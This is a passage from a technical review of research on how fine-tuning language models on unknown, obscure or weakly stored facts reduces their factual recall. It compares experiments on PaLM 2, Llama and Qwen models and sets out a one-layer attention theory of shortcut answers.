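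Kaplan and colleagues provided stronger causal evidence in 2026. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on their even mix of HighlyKnown and Unknown examples, then repeated the training with only the HighlyKnown examples. The held-out questions were also all HighlyKnown.

In the run with both kinds of example, accuracy on the held-out questions peaked at 93% within the first one or two epochs. It began to fall as the model started to learn the Unknown facts, levelled off once the model had learned them, and ended at 78.0%, 15 points below the peak. In the run without Unknown examples, accuracy stayed flat and ended at 95.8%.

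The two larger models behaved the same way. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B ended at 85–86% accuracy on the held-out questions when trained on both known and unknown facts, and at 95–97% when trained on known facts only.

The 15-point loss on questions the model had reliably answered is much larger than PaLM 2's net 6% loss between its best epoch and convergence, though the two are not directly comparable because the teams trained different models with different settings. Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less securely. On MaybeKnown questions, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43% when the training set included Unknown examples, and to about 60% when it did not.

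Training on known facts alone still lowered accuracy on some stored facts. On WeaklyKnown questions, which the model had never answered correctly with its top answer, accuracy fell from 15–17% to 4–5% in the run without Unknown examples, while the run with both kinds of example ended at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on facts the model knows well may make it harder for the model to recall those it knows less well. The flat curve in their main comparison therefore applies to facts that the model knew well.

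Removing the Unknown examples for that comparison also halved the training set, so the model received 500 updates per epoch instead of 1,000. Some of its stability might come from having changed less. Another set of runs helps with this objection because they all used the same training examples. In each run, the researchers updated only some of the model's parameters, which changed how many Unknown facts it could learn. In the table, the "expanding" part of a feed-forward layer turns its input into a longer list of numbers, and the "compressing" part turns the result back into a shorter one.

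| Parameters updated | Accuracy on Unknown training examples | Accuracy on held-out known questions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers, compressing part | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward layers, expanding part | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward layers, both parts | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Whole model | 94.6% | 78.0% |

The more Unknown facts the model learned, the more held-out questions it got wrong. A straight line between the first and last rows predicts accuracy of 91.9% for the second row and 89.4% for the third, close to the measured 91.8% and 88.3%. This gives some support to the claim that accuracy falls linearly when half the training examples are Known. However, no run learned between a quarter and nine tenths of the Unknown facts, so that range is untested.

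Held-out accuracy also varied for reasons other than learning new facts. When the researchers updated only one of the four sets of weights in the attention layers, the model learned less than 1% of the Unknown facts whichever set they chose, yet held-out accuracy ranged from 90.1% to 92.7%. The lowest of these figures is below the accuracy of the run that learned 8.6% of the Unknown facts. Differences of two or three points between such runs may therefore have nothing to do with new facts, but the fall from 93% to 78% is far too large to explain this way.

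Removing the Unknown examples shows that they cause the damage, but they may differ from Known examples in ways other than being new to the model. For instance, their subjects are likely to be more obscure, and their answers may be longer or rarer names. Dang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by inventing people, known and unknown, from the same pools of names, universities and other attributes. The only systematic difference was whether the model had read about them in an earlier round of training. Replacing the known examples of one type of fact with unknown ones still cut accuracy on that type by more than half.

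### Damage to relations the model did not train on

Most of the test questions so far have concerned the same relations as the training examples, so a model that learns many new locations might become worse only at locations. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tested the model on the seven relations they had reserved. Accuracy was again lower when the training set had a larger Unknown share, and most of the harm again came once the model had fitted the Unknown examples. The drop reached 6 percentage points, compared with 14 on the trained relations.

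One of the Unknown training questions is "Where is Benedict located?", and one of the questions from the reserved relations is "Who founded Science of Mind?" They share no subject, relation or answer. Yet learning many facts like the first made the model more likely to get questions like the second wrong, including ones it could answer correctly before.

For the reserved relations, the regression gives accuracy as 36.2 + 3.2 × (Known examples fitted / all examples) − 3.0 × (Unknown examples fitted / all examples), with an R² of 0.95. A model that has fitted a set of only Known examples would therefore score 39.4%, and one that has fitted a set of only Unknown examples would score 33.2%. This difference of 6.2 points agrees with the largest drop the researchers report. Fitting an Unknown example lowers accuracy a little over a third as much here as on the trained relations. The data points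 are again successive epochs, so the same caution applies to the coefficients.

Other models show a similar spread. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 models on ten location topics from EntityQuestions and tested them on those topics and the other 14. They sorted the facts by how often the original model completed them correctly over many attempts. In the comparison below, each model was trained for one pass on 1,920 examples. "Half-known" facts are those the original model completed correctly in more than a quarter and up to half of the attempts.

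| Model | Topics tested | Score after training on unknown facts | Score after training on half-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | The 10 trained topics | 45.5% | 57.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | The 14 other topics | 46.2% | 53.7% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | The 10 trained topics | 40.8% | 54.9% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | The 14 other topics | 52.9% | 57.7% |

These scores give equal weight to five groups of test questions, from those the original model never got right to those it nearly always did. The last group shows lost knowledge most clearly. On the 14 untrained topics, LLaMA-3-8B answered 80.3% of the questions in this group correctly after training on unknown facts, and 87.9% after training on half-known ones. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 85.7% and 92.0%.

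Ye and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B scored 8.9 points lower on the trained topics after training on 1,920 unknown facts than after training on 240. Useless examples would not have lowered the score, so this suggests that the unknown facts did harm. Comparing training on unknown facts with training on half-known facts could not show this by itself, because the half-known facts might have done good instead. Scores also fell beyond 240 examples when the researchers used facts that the models knew better, though less steeply, so unfamiliar facts probably account for only part of the loss.

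Dang and colleagues found that learning unknown facts reduced accuracy much more on questions about the same relation than on questions about other relations. In their experiment with real questions, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 questions from each of four relations, then replaced the known questions of one relation with unknown ones. Accuracy on that relation fell by 37% on average. This is a relative fall, for example from 50% correct to about 32%. On the other three relations accuracy fell by 3.3%, with a standard deviation just as large, so there may have been no consistent effect. The model was still training on known examples of those three relations, which probably protected its accuracy on them. On 1,000 questions from across EntityQuestions, accuracy fell by 6.9%.

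Gekhman and colleagues take the spread as further evidence for the conjecture that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers that its own knowledge does not support. Such a habit could carry over from questions about places to questions about founders. The spread also counts against the narrowest alternative, in which new locations only displace old locations. But a general habit of guessing does not readily explain why the damage is so much greater on the relations that supplied the unknown facts. The habit might depend on how a question is worded, or new facts might disturb similar stored facts more than dissimilar ones. The accuracy figures alone are compatible with both explanations.

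## Training on less popular facts

Fine-tuning can harm a model's recall even when the model has already learned the training facts, if it stored them weakly. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan found this in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024). They fine-tuned models on questions about either well-known or obscure subjects, then asked about other subjects. All the training answers were true, and in the researchers' simulation the model had seen every one of them in pre-training. The models trained on obscure subjects still recalled other facts less well than those trained on well-known subjects.

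Training on an Unknown example requires the model to store new information, which might overwrite what it stored before. A fact the model already knows requires no new storage, so any harm from training on it must arise in another way. If only unknown facts did harm, a developer could remove the questions the model gets wrong and safely train on the rest. That filter would not be enough if weakly stored facts also do harm, because the model can answer some questions about them correctly.

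### A simulation in which the model has seen every fact

Nobody outside a few companies can count how often a given fact appeared in a large model's pre-training data, so the researchers first built a small artificial language. Each fact in it is a sequence of three tokens, one each for the subject, relation and answer, like (Paris, country, France). At each pre-training step, they drew a relation uniformly at random and a subject from a Zipf distribution, in which the k-th most popular subject appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^α. If α is 1, the most popular subject appears 100 times as often as the hundredth, and if α is 0.5, it appears 10 times as often. Real text is similarly uneven, with a few subjects that appear constantly and many that rarely appear.

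The researchers then fine-tuned the model to answer questions in a new format. For each relation, they introduced a question token that had never appeared in pre-training, and the model had to learn to respond to (Paris, question about country) as it would to (Paris, country). They fine-tuned one copy of the model on facts about the most popular subjects in the fine-tuning data and another on facts about the least popular, then tested both on held-out facts.

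Training on the popular subjects gave about 10% higher accuracy. The advantage doubled when the researchers widened the test from the most popular 5% of subjects to the most popular 10%, and it persisted as they added more obscure ones. The advantage appeared even when the pre-trained model could complete every fact in the original format. By that test, the model already knew all the training facts, so the difference can't come from teaching it new ones.

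The researchers then varied the pre-training. A larger α, which makes the tail longer, widened the gap between the two training sets, and a smaller α nearly closed it. More pre-training steps also narrowed it. With extra steps, the model sees even the rarest facts more often and so presumably stores them more firmly. The extra steps do not change which subjects are the most popular, so a subject's rank cannot explain the narrowing. Ghosal and colleagues doubt that real models see rare facts often enough for this to happen, because developers typically pass through the pre-training text only about once, and many facts appear in it only a few times.

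### Famous and obscure subjects with the same answers

With real models, popular and obscure subjects are hard to compare fairly because people ask different questions about them and the answers differ too. The researchers therefore used PopQA, a public collection of questions that gives each subject a popularity score based on its Wikipedia page. They kept three relations and, within each, only the questions that had the most common answer. They split these questions in half by the popularity of their subjects.

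| Question | Answer | Subject in the more popular half (score) | Subject in the less popular half (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what country is …? | USA | Chrysler (55,586) | Robinson (142) |
| What sport does … play? | Soccer | Matty Blair (50,643) | Patrick Edema (46) |
| What is …'s occupation? | Actor | Vanessa Angel (157,667) | Edwin Wallock (68) |

The test used only questions from these relations that had other answers, so a model that had only learned to reply "actor" to every question about an occupation would get all the occupation questions wrong. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the more popular half and 37.4% after training on the less popular half. A model that was not fine-tuned and received only the question scored 20.1%.

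Both training sets therefore helped a good deal, probably because both taught the model to give a short answer. The set with obscure subjects helped less than the set with popular ones, by 7.1 points. Since the two sets had the same relations and answers, the difference must come from the subjects.

But obscure subjects differ from famous ones in more than how firmly a model has stored them. Many places are called Robinson, so the question about its country doesn't identify which one is meant. A model may also never have learned that Edwin Wallock was an actor, which would make that example Unknown and not just obscure. The researchers did not sort the training questions by whether the model could already answer them, so only their simulation separates weakly stored facts from unknown ones.

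### The largest gains are on less popular questions

Training on popular facts had the largest advantage on questions about less popular subjects. On the most popular fifth of the test questions, the two training sets gave similar results, and the gap widened as less popular questions were included. If there was no gap in the top fifth, the gap on the rest must have averaged about 8.9 points to produce 7.1 overall. Closer resemblance to the test questions cannot explain the advantage, because the advantage was largest on the questions that the popular training set resembled least.

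Ghosal and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger sets of questions from PopQA and EntityQuestions, using the base versions of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. They chose the learning rate, stopping point and other settings separately for each model and training set, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the differences. With both models, training on the more popular half worked better than training on the less popular half. The paper reports an overall advantage of 6% on PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions.

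The third test used history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. These questions often have no single subject to look up on Wikipedia, so the researchers sorted them by the pre-trained model's loss on the correct answer. This is a measure of familiarity more than of popularity. Ghosal and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Training questions | Llama 7B | Mistral 7B |
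|---|---|---|
| Most familiar | 61.4% | 68.7% |
| All | 58.8% | 67.4% |
| Least familiar | 55.6% | 59.4% |

Training on the most familiar questions gave accuracy 5.8 points higher than training on the least familiar with Llama, and 9.3 points higher with Mistral. Adding less familiar questions to the familiar ones lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with Llama and 1.3 with Mistral (middle row), so they were harmful and not merely useless. On PopQA and EntityQuestions, the best set of popular questions did at least as well as the full training set. However, other experiments have found that the facts a model knows best are not the best training data.

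Another comparison suggests that a moderate number of popular facts is enough to prevent most of the harm. When the researchers trained on a randomly chosen half of the questions, accuracy was well above that of the less popular half and only slightly below that of the more popular half. A random half contains about as many obscure subjects as popular ones, so its score should have been about midway between the other two if each example added or subtracted a fixed amount. Instead, each popular example seems to have offset more than one obscure one. Dang and colleagues similarly found that a few known examples of the same type reduced the damage from unknown ones. Developers may therefore gain little by sorting an ordinary mixture of questions, but could lose much more accuracy if nearly all their questions are obscure.

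The choice of training set mattered most for test questions between about the 30th and 60th percentiles of popularity. A plausible reason is that the model recalls the most famous facts whatever it trains on, never learned many of the most obscure ones, and has stored facts in between that it can easily fail to recall.

### A model with two sources for its answer

To explain these results, Ghosal and colleagues consider two ways a model can answer a question about someone's occupation. It can recall what it has stored about the person, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation, such as "actor". They call the second way a shortcut, and their theory describes how training on weakly stored facts could favour it.

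They analyse a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cut down to a single attention layer. Its prompt has two tokens, the subject and the question token. Attention gives each of them a weight, and the two weights add up to 1. The layer also holds a table of numbers, called the value matrix, that gives each token a score for every possible answer. The model adds the scores up, and the answer with the highest total wins:

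total for an answer = (attention to subject × subject's score for the answer) + (attention to question × question's score for the answer)

Factual salience is the score the correct answer gets from the subject alone. In the paper's notation it is S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s), where φ turns a token into a vector and W_V is the value matrix. The vectors are orthogonal, meaning that no two tokens overlap, so the formula picks one entry out of the matrix. The definition leaves out the question token because that token is new at the start of fine-tuning, so the model can only draw on what it has stored under the subject.

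Salience increases with popularity in this model. The researchers prove that, after one pass through the pre-training data, a fact's salience is at least proportional to the number of times its subject and relation appeared together. The proof assumes that the weights stay within fixed bounds and that the subject does not appear too often in other contexts. They cite this theorem to justify using popularity as a stand-in for salience in large models, where nobody knows how to calculate salience directly.

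They also prove that a model can hold every fact and still answer wrongly. Take a value matrix that gives only correct answers when attention is split evenly. With less attention on the subject, some answers become wrong, although nothing in the value matrix has changed. An error is certain once

attention to subject × salience ≤ attention to question × d

where d is the question's score for its favourite answer minus its score for the correct one. The researchers call this condition attention imbalance. The lower a fact's salience, the smaller the shift in attention that hides it.

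### How "actor" becomes the default occupation

Fine-tuning changes attention as well as the stored scores. For each training example, the update moves attention towards whichever token is more relevant to the correct answer. A token's relevance is its score for the correct answer minus its average score across all answers, with each answer weighted by the probability the model currently gives it.

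Suppose the only occupations are actor and journalist. Many of the training answers have been "actor", so the question token now has a score of 3 for "actor" and 1 for "journalist". Attention is still evenly split. The next training example is about an actor. The table compares two cases, one where the model has stored this person's occupation well and one where it has stored it weakly. The person's score for "journalist" is 0 in both cases. All the numbers are invented.

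| | Well-stored actor | Weakly stored actor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's score for "actor" (salience) | 6 | 1 |
| Total for "actor" | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Total for "journalist" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of "actor" | 98.2% | 81.8% |
| Relevance of the subject | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Relevance of the question | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Attention moves towards | the subject | the question |

In both cases the model already answers correctly, and training only makes it more confident. For the well-stored actor, the subject's scores favour "actor" more strongly than the question's do, so attention to the subject rises. For the weakly stored actor, the question's scores favour "actor" more strongly, so attention to the subject falls and the model moves towards the shortcut, even though the training example is true and the model knows the answer.

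The push extends to people who were not in the training data because an update changes both a number specific to the trained subject and a number that sets how much attention the question token gives itself. The second number is used for every subject that appears with that question. If the attention layer's raw score is 0 for a subject and x for the question token, attention to the subject is 1/(1 + eˣ). It falls from 50% when x is 0 to 30% when x is 0.85 and 20% when x is 1.39.

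Suppose we now test the model on two journalists who were not in the fine-tuning data. The famous one has a salience of 6 and the less famous one has a salience of 3. Both have a score of 0 for "actor".

| Attention to the subject | Famous journalist: totals for "journalist" and "actor" | Less famous journalist: totals for "journalist" and "actor" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 and 1.5, correct | 2.0 and 1.5, correct |
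| 30% | 2.5 and 2.1, correct | 1.6 and 2.1, wrong |
| 20% | 2.0 and 2.4, wrong | 1.4 and 2.4, wrong |

The model starts to call the less famous journalist an actor before it makes the same mistake about the more famous one, although its stored scores for both people have not changed. This would explain why the choice of training set matters most for less popular questions. It would also explain the result with the random half, because training on well-stored examples moves the model's attention back towards the subject, whether or not the subject is famous.

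The theory does not explain all the damage in the earlier experiments. In its one-layer model, each relation has its own question token and shares no question words with other relations, so learning about occupations would shift attention only in questions about occupations. But Gekhman and colleagues found that training on one group of relations also reduced accuracy on others. In a real model, the shift might spread to other relations because their questions share words such as "what" and "who".

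### What the one-layer model leaves out

Ghosal and colleagues checked their theory by training a one-layer transformer on the artificial language. As fine-tuning continued, attention to the question approached 1, attention to the subject approached 0, and accuracy fell steeply. They also measured attention in Llama 7B after the experiment with USA, soccer and actor. Beyond the first few layers, the model trained on obscure subjects paid markedly less attention to the subject's name than the model trained on popular ones. This agrees with the theory but does not show that the lower attention caused the errors. Dang and colleagues later measured a similar decline in attention as the share of unknown facts rose, and their attempts to prevent it had mixed results.

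The simplified model adds a score from the subject to a score from the question, so it can fail when two relations share answers. Suppose one person was born in Paris and died in London, and another was born in London and died in Paris. With attention split evenly, no set of scores can get all four facts right. The theorem about hidden facts assumes a model that answers everything correctly with an even split, so it does not cover cases like this.

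The model also has no feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts in real language models. Yet when Kaplan and colleagues trained the attention and feed-forward layers separately, training the feed-forward layers caused nearly all the damage. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that places the whole effect in the attention weights, but it does not refute the theory. Half of their examples were facts their model knew well, which should keep attention on the subject. Changes in the feed-forward layers can also alter which tokens later attention layers attend to, even if the attention weights stay fixed.

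Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, added a feed-forward layer to the analysis. In a small test with 1,000 subjects, a one-layer model with only attention failed to learn its pre-training data. Its loss was 5.59, while the lowest possible loss was 0.80. With a feed-forward layer, the loss fell to 0.81. Ghosal and colleagues had argued that an attention-only model can memorise every fact. The two results probably differ because Ghosal and colleagues gave every token its own dimension, whereas Xu and Chen fitted thousands of tokens into 50 dimensions, where they must overlap. Real models also have far more facts than dimensions, so Ghosal and colleagues' result, which assumes orthogonal vectors, may not apply to them.

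### A rival explanation of why popular facts help

Xu and Chen also give a different reason for the advantage of popular facts. Pre-training text expresses a popular fact in several ways, such as "was born in", "comes from" and "is a native of", but may express a rare fact in only one. In their theory, fine-tuning connects the new question format to these phrasings. Once it has connected enough of them, the model can answer questions about facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. A popular training fact connects several phrasings at once, so fine-tuning requires fewer examples.

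They prove that, under certain conditions, the error rate on facts left out of fine-tuning is at most

R × exp(−N K² / (2R²))

where R is the number of phrasings in the language, K is the number of phrasings per popular fact, and N is the number of fine-tuning examples. With 10 phrasings in the language, 5 per fact and 40 examples, the formula gives about 0.07, or an error rate of at most 7%. With only one phrasing per fact, the same 40 examples give 8.2, which is no guarantee at all because an error rate cannot exceed 1. It would take 1,000 examples to get back to 7%. The proof requires several constants to be large enough, so these figures only illustrate how much the number of phrasings matters.

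Xu and Chen's theory implies that training on obscure facts is inefficient but should eventually work with enough of them, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' theory implies that such facts push the model in the wrong direction, so adding more could make things worse. The drop on MMLU when the less familiar questions were added favours Ghosal and colleagues' theory. But Xu and Chen's analysis also allows for harm from training too long, because the model can link the question format directly to the training answers. This is similar to "actor" becoming the default, but it happens in the feed-forward layer.

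Xu and Chen tested the effect on a newer and smaller model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, using PopQA questions about capitals. The model answered 26.4% of the test questions correctly after training on places with many Wikipedia page views, and 20.9% after training on places with few. The gap is close in size to the one in the earlier experiments, but a default answer is a less likely cause here. Answering "actor" for everyone's occupation would be right for thousands of people, but few places share a capital, so always giving the same city would fit almost none of the training examples. Better coverage of phrasings could explain the gap, as could the model not knowing many of the obscure capitals.

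### Can a better prompt bring the facts back?

If fine-tuning only hides stored facts, a suitable prompt should be able to recover them. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, provide some evidence on this, although they compared training on known and unknown facts and did not sort by popularity. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to convergence on PopQA questions. The model scored 35.6% after training on known facts and 27.0% after training on unknown ones. Adding solved examples with written-out reasoning to the prompt raised the scores to 38.7% and 37.9%, which reduced the gap from 8.6 points to 0.8.

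Much of what the second model seemed to have lost was therefore still in its parameters. However, the researchers chose the prompt that worked best for the model trained on unknown facts, so the remaining gap looks smaller than it would with a typical prompt. On MMLU, solved examples in the prompt raised both models' scores but widened the gap from 3.2 points to 13.3. Gong and colleagues offer another theory, in which fine-tuning adds links to a network of facts. Well-known facts lie in dense parts of the network, so learning one creates links that help with others, while an obscure fact has few neighbours. They acknowledge that this does not fully explain the MMLU result.

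Common associations can also override stored facts in models that nobody has fine-tuned for an experiment. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described a scientist in a way that fitted two people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. In one example, the physicist did not formulate special relativity, which rules out Albert Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi. A model may still choose Einstein because his name is closely tied to relativity. Across eight set-ups of recent GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had to reply with only a name. Models made many of these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. The results make it more plausible that current models use shortcuts, but the study did not test whether training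 on obscure facts encourages them.

### Popularity as a measure of storage

Most of these experiments use Wikipedia traffic as a rough estimate of how often a fact appeared in a model's pre-training data. In PopQA, the actress Vanessa Angel has a popularity score nearly three times Chrysler's, yet the carmaker almost certainly appears in far more text. Every fact about a subject also gets the same score, so a celebrity's birthplace and an obscure detail of their career count as equally popular.

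Popularity seems to reflect how easily a model can recall what it has stored. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. For 10 of 13 models, the two groups differed substantially more in how often the model could recall a stored fact than in how often it had stored the fact at all. The exceptions were three of the smaller Gemma 3 models. This supports the assumption that many obscure facts are stored in a model but hard for it to recall. Calderon and colleagues consider page visits an imperfect measure and expect a more direct one to show a stronger pattern.

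Popularity also affects how well a model memorises the training examples themselves. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) reports that when models were fine-tuned on the database identifiers of biomedical terms, they memorised those of more popular terms more easily, up to a ceiling. Fine-tuning helped little with the most common terms because the models already knew them, and little with the rarest because the models had seen too little of them before fine-tuning.

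Fine-tuning can also damage popular facts more than obscure ones. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) examines fine-tuning that updates a model's knowledge, using a network of linked facts from Wikipedia. Among facts that the model had right beforehand, those with more links to other facts were more likely to go wrong. The paper measures popularity by number of links rather than page traffic, but the result is still evidence against the idea that well-established facts are hard to dislodge. The paper suggests that obscure and popular facts may fail for different reasons. A model may lose obscure facts because keeping them does little to reduce the training loss, and popular ones because the new fact conflicts directly with what the model already associates with them. If so, salience may protect a fact from training on unrelated subjects but not from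 training on closely connected facts.

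## Which known facts are best to train on

The popularity experiments suggest training on the facts that the model has stored most firmly. But when Gekhman and colleagues graded facts by questioning the model itself, they found that training PaLM 2-S only on facts it always got right worked less well than training it on facts it got right some of the time.

### Training on one grade at a time

The researchers trained the model on each of the four grades separately and on a set of the same size that mixed them in their natural proportions. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly at its best epoch and, after the arrow, at epoch 50.

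| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
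| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

At the best epoch, training on MaybeKnown facts gave an overall accuracy 3.1 points higher than training on HighlyKnown facts. Of those points, 2.5 came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%, a difference of about 265 correct answers. The two models did about equally well on HighlyKnown questions.

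At the best epoch, training on the natural mix worked as well as training on the MaybeKnown set, although only about a quarter of the questions in the mix were MaybeKnown. As with popularity, sorting the facts may therefore help a developer little if training stops early. With longer training, the score fell by 1.7 points for the mix but by only 0.4 for the MaybeKnown set, which was not statistically significant. The significance tests compared scores across 100 subsets of the test questions, so they do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

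Long training on only Unknown facts cut accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95.6% to 55.8%, a loss of about 980 correct answers. The model gained about 200 correct answers on WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions.

Training on WeaklyKnown facts lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions by 21.5 points, about half the drop from training on Unknown facts, but it doubled accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions. Filtering out only the Unknown facts would therefore leave some harmful examples in the training set. Some of this harm, though, may come from Unknown facts that were misclassified as WeaklyKnown because the model happened to guess the right answer.

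### Half-known facts in Llama models

Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in five models: LLaMA 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and LLaMA 3 with 8 and 70 billion. They measured knowledge by asking each original model to complete statements such as "Painblanc is located in". They worded each statement in 21 ways and sampled ten completions of each wording, then sorted the facts into five groups by the share of the 210 completions that contained the correct answer.

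The training sets ranged from 60 examples to every available fact in a group. The table shows LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on the trained topics after training on 1,920 examples. The percentages in the headings and first column are the share of attempts the model got right before fine-tuning.

| Training facts | Average of the five groups | Test: 0% | Test: up to 25% | Test: 25–50% | Test: 50–75% | Test: over 75% |
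|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.5 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 55.0 | 71.1 | 83.5 |
| Up to 25% | 52.7 | 1.0 | 40.1 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 84.2 |
| 25–50% | 57.5 | 0.8 | 36.6 | 75.6 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| 50–75% | 55.2 | 0.6 | 27.2 | 70.3 | 85.9 | 91.7 |
| Over 75% | 53.9 | 0.6 | 24.3 | 68.3 | 83.3 | 93.2 |

For every group of test questions, the best facts to train on were those the model knew to the same degree. Half-known facts (25–50%) gave the best average result because they also worked fairly well for the other groups.

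The equal weighting of the groups matters because 63% of the test questions belong to the two least-known groups. If every question counts equally, training on half-known facts still gives the highest accuracy, 44.4%. But the best-known facts give 38.7%, less than the 42.2% from facts that the model had completed correctly in up to a quarter of attempts. The ranking of training sets therefore depends partly on which questions the test contains.

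The best group also varies between models. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, trained four models on 60 examples from each group. On the trained topics, LLaMA-2-7B did best with facts it had completed correctly in up to a quarter of attempts. LLaMA-2-13B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B did best with the 50–75% group. The best-known facts did not give the highest average for any of the four, but some gaps were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

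In the 2025 study, more training data also often made the models worse. LLaMA-3 models scored highest with about 240 examples and close to their lowest when trained on all the available facts in a group. The largest reported drop between 240 and 1,920 examples was 14%, but it compares training on 240 half-known facts with training on 1,920 unknown ones, so it combines the effects of quantity and familiarity.

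Training on the larger set lowered LLaMA-3-8B's performance by 8.9 points when the facts were unknown, but by only about 1.6 points when they were half-known. The gap between the two kinds of fact therefore grew from about 5 points to 12.1, which is the basis for the paper's claim that the choice of facts can change performance by over 12%.

### Undoing part of the training

Ye and colleagues measured how much each fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B differed from the original model in the probabilities it gave for the first token of the answer, using questions the original knew well. The difference shrank as the number of training examples rose from 60 to 240, then grew with further examples, most of all in models trained on the least-known facts. Accuracy fell as the difference grew.

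They then reset some parameters to their original values, starting with those that had changed most relative to their original size. The next table shows the average score for the five groups of test questions after this reset. These figures come from individual models, so the starting scores differ slightly from the averages above, which are over repeated runs.

| Training facts (1,920 examples) | No reset | 20% of parameters reset | 40% reset | 60% reset |
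|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 1.5 |
| Up to 25% | 52.4 | 58.3 | 22.1 | 1.1 |
| 25–50% | 58.8 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| 50–75% | 57.7 | 58.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Over 75% | 55.2 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 0.6 |

Resetting 20% of the parameters improved all five models. The model trained on unknown facts gained the most, 9.9 points. Resetting 40% raised its score to 55.4, about the same as a model trained on only 240 unknown facts (55.3), so the reset roughly undid the damage from the additional 1,680 examples.

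The 20% reset erased few of the new facts. After one pass of training, the model trained on unknown facts could answer 16.6% of its training questions, and after the reset it could still answer 15.2%. The model trained on half-known facts improved on its training questions after the reset, from 83.4% to 89.1%. Much of the damage could therefore be undone while keeping most of what the models had learned.

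This is the basis for the paper's claim that up to 90% of the parameter updates add nothing to the model's knowledge. The 90% is a share of the total change, and about a fifth of the parameters account for it. But the researchers divided each change by the parameter's original size, so a move from 0.001 to 0.003 counts ten times as much as a move from 0.5 to 0.6. Parameters that started near zero can make up most of the total while hardly moving, so the figure may exaggerate how much of the training was useless.

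The collapse at 60% shows that some of the smaller changes are essential, perhaps because they teach the model to reply in the required format. The safe share to reset also differs between training sets, since resetting 40% did little harm to some models and ruined others. The highest score was 62.2, against 58.7 for ordinary fine-tuning on a random mixture of facts, but the researchers tried several shares and reported the best result. A developer would need a separate set of questions to choose the share.

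### Why popular facts can still help

Ghosal and colleagues found an advantage for the more popular half of a dataset. Half a dataset is a much broader selection than a single grade, so their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with these results, although it seems to.

HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions make up 49% of the collection that Gekhman and colleagues graded. If page counts ranked facts exactly by how well PaLM 2-S knew them, the more popular half would consist almost entirely of these two grades, and the less popular half of WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions. Training on one grade at a time also gave better results for the two grades in the more popular half. Accuracy at the best epoch was 40.5% for HighlyKnown and 43.6% for MaybeKnown facts, compared with 39.2% for WeaklyKnown and 37.5% for Unknown facts.

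The results for different test questions also follow a similar pattern. Ghosal and colleagues found that popular training facts helped most with moderately popular questions. Likewise, training on HighlyKnown rather than Unknown facts raised accuracy most on MaybeKnown questions, by 7.2 points, compared with 3.1 on HighlyKnown questions and 2.5 on WeaklyKnown ones. HighlyKnown facts were poor preparation for MaybeKnown questions only in comparison with MaybeKnown facts, so that result does not conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding.

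The theory that Ghosal and colleagues proposed can accommodate this as well, although they do not draw the conclusion themselves. In their one-layer model, the update to attention shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the answer. With the invented scores used earlier for actors, the push towards the subject is

(S − 2) × (1 − p)

where S is the salience of the fact and p is the probability that the model already gives the correct answer. A salience of 1 gives −0.18, a push away from the subject. A salience of 4 gives 0.09, and a salience of 12 only 0.01, because the model has almost nothing left to correct. Facts of middling strength could therefore be the most useful in training, even if the best-stored facts do no harm.

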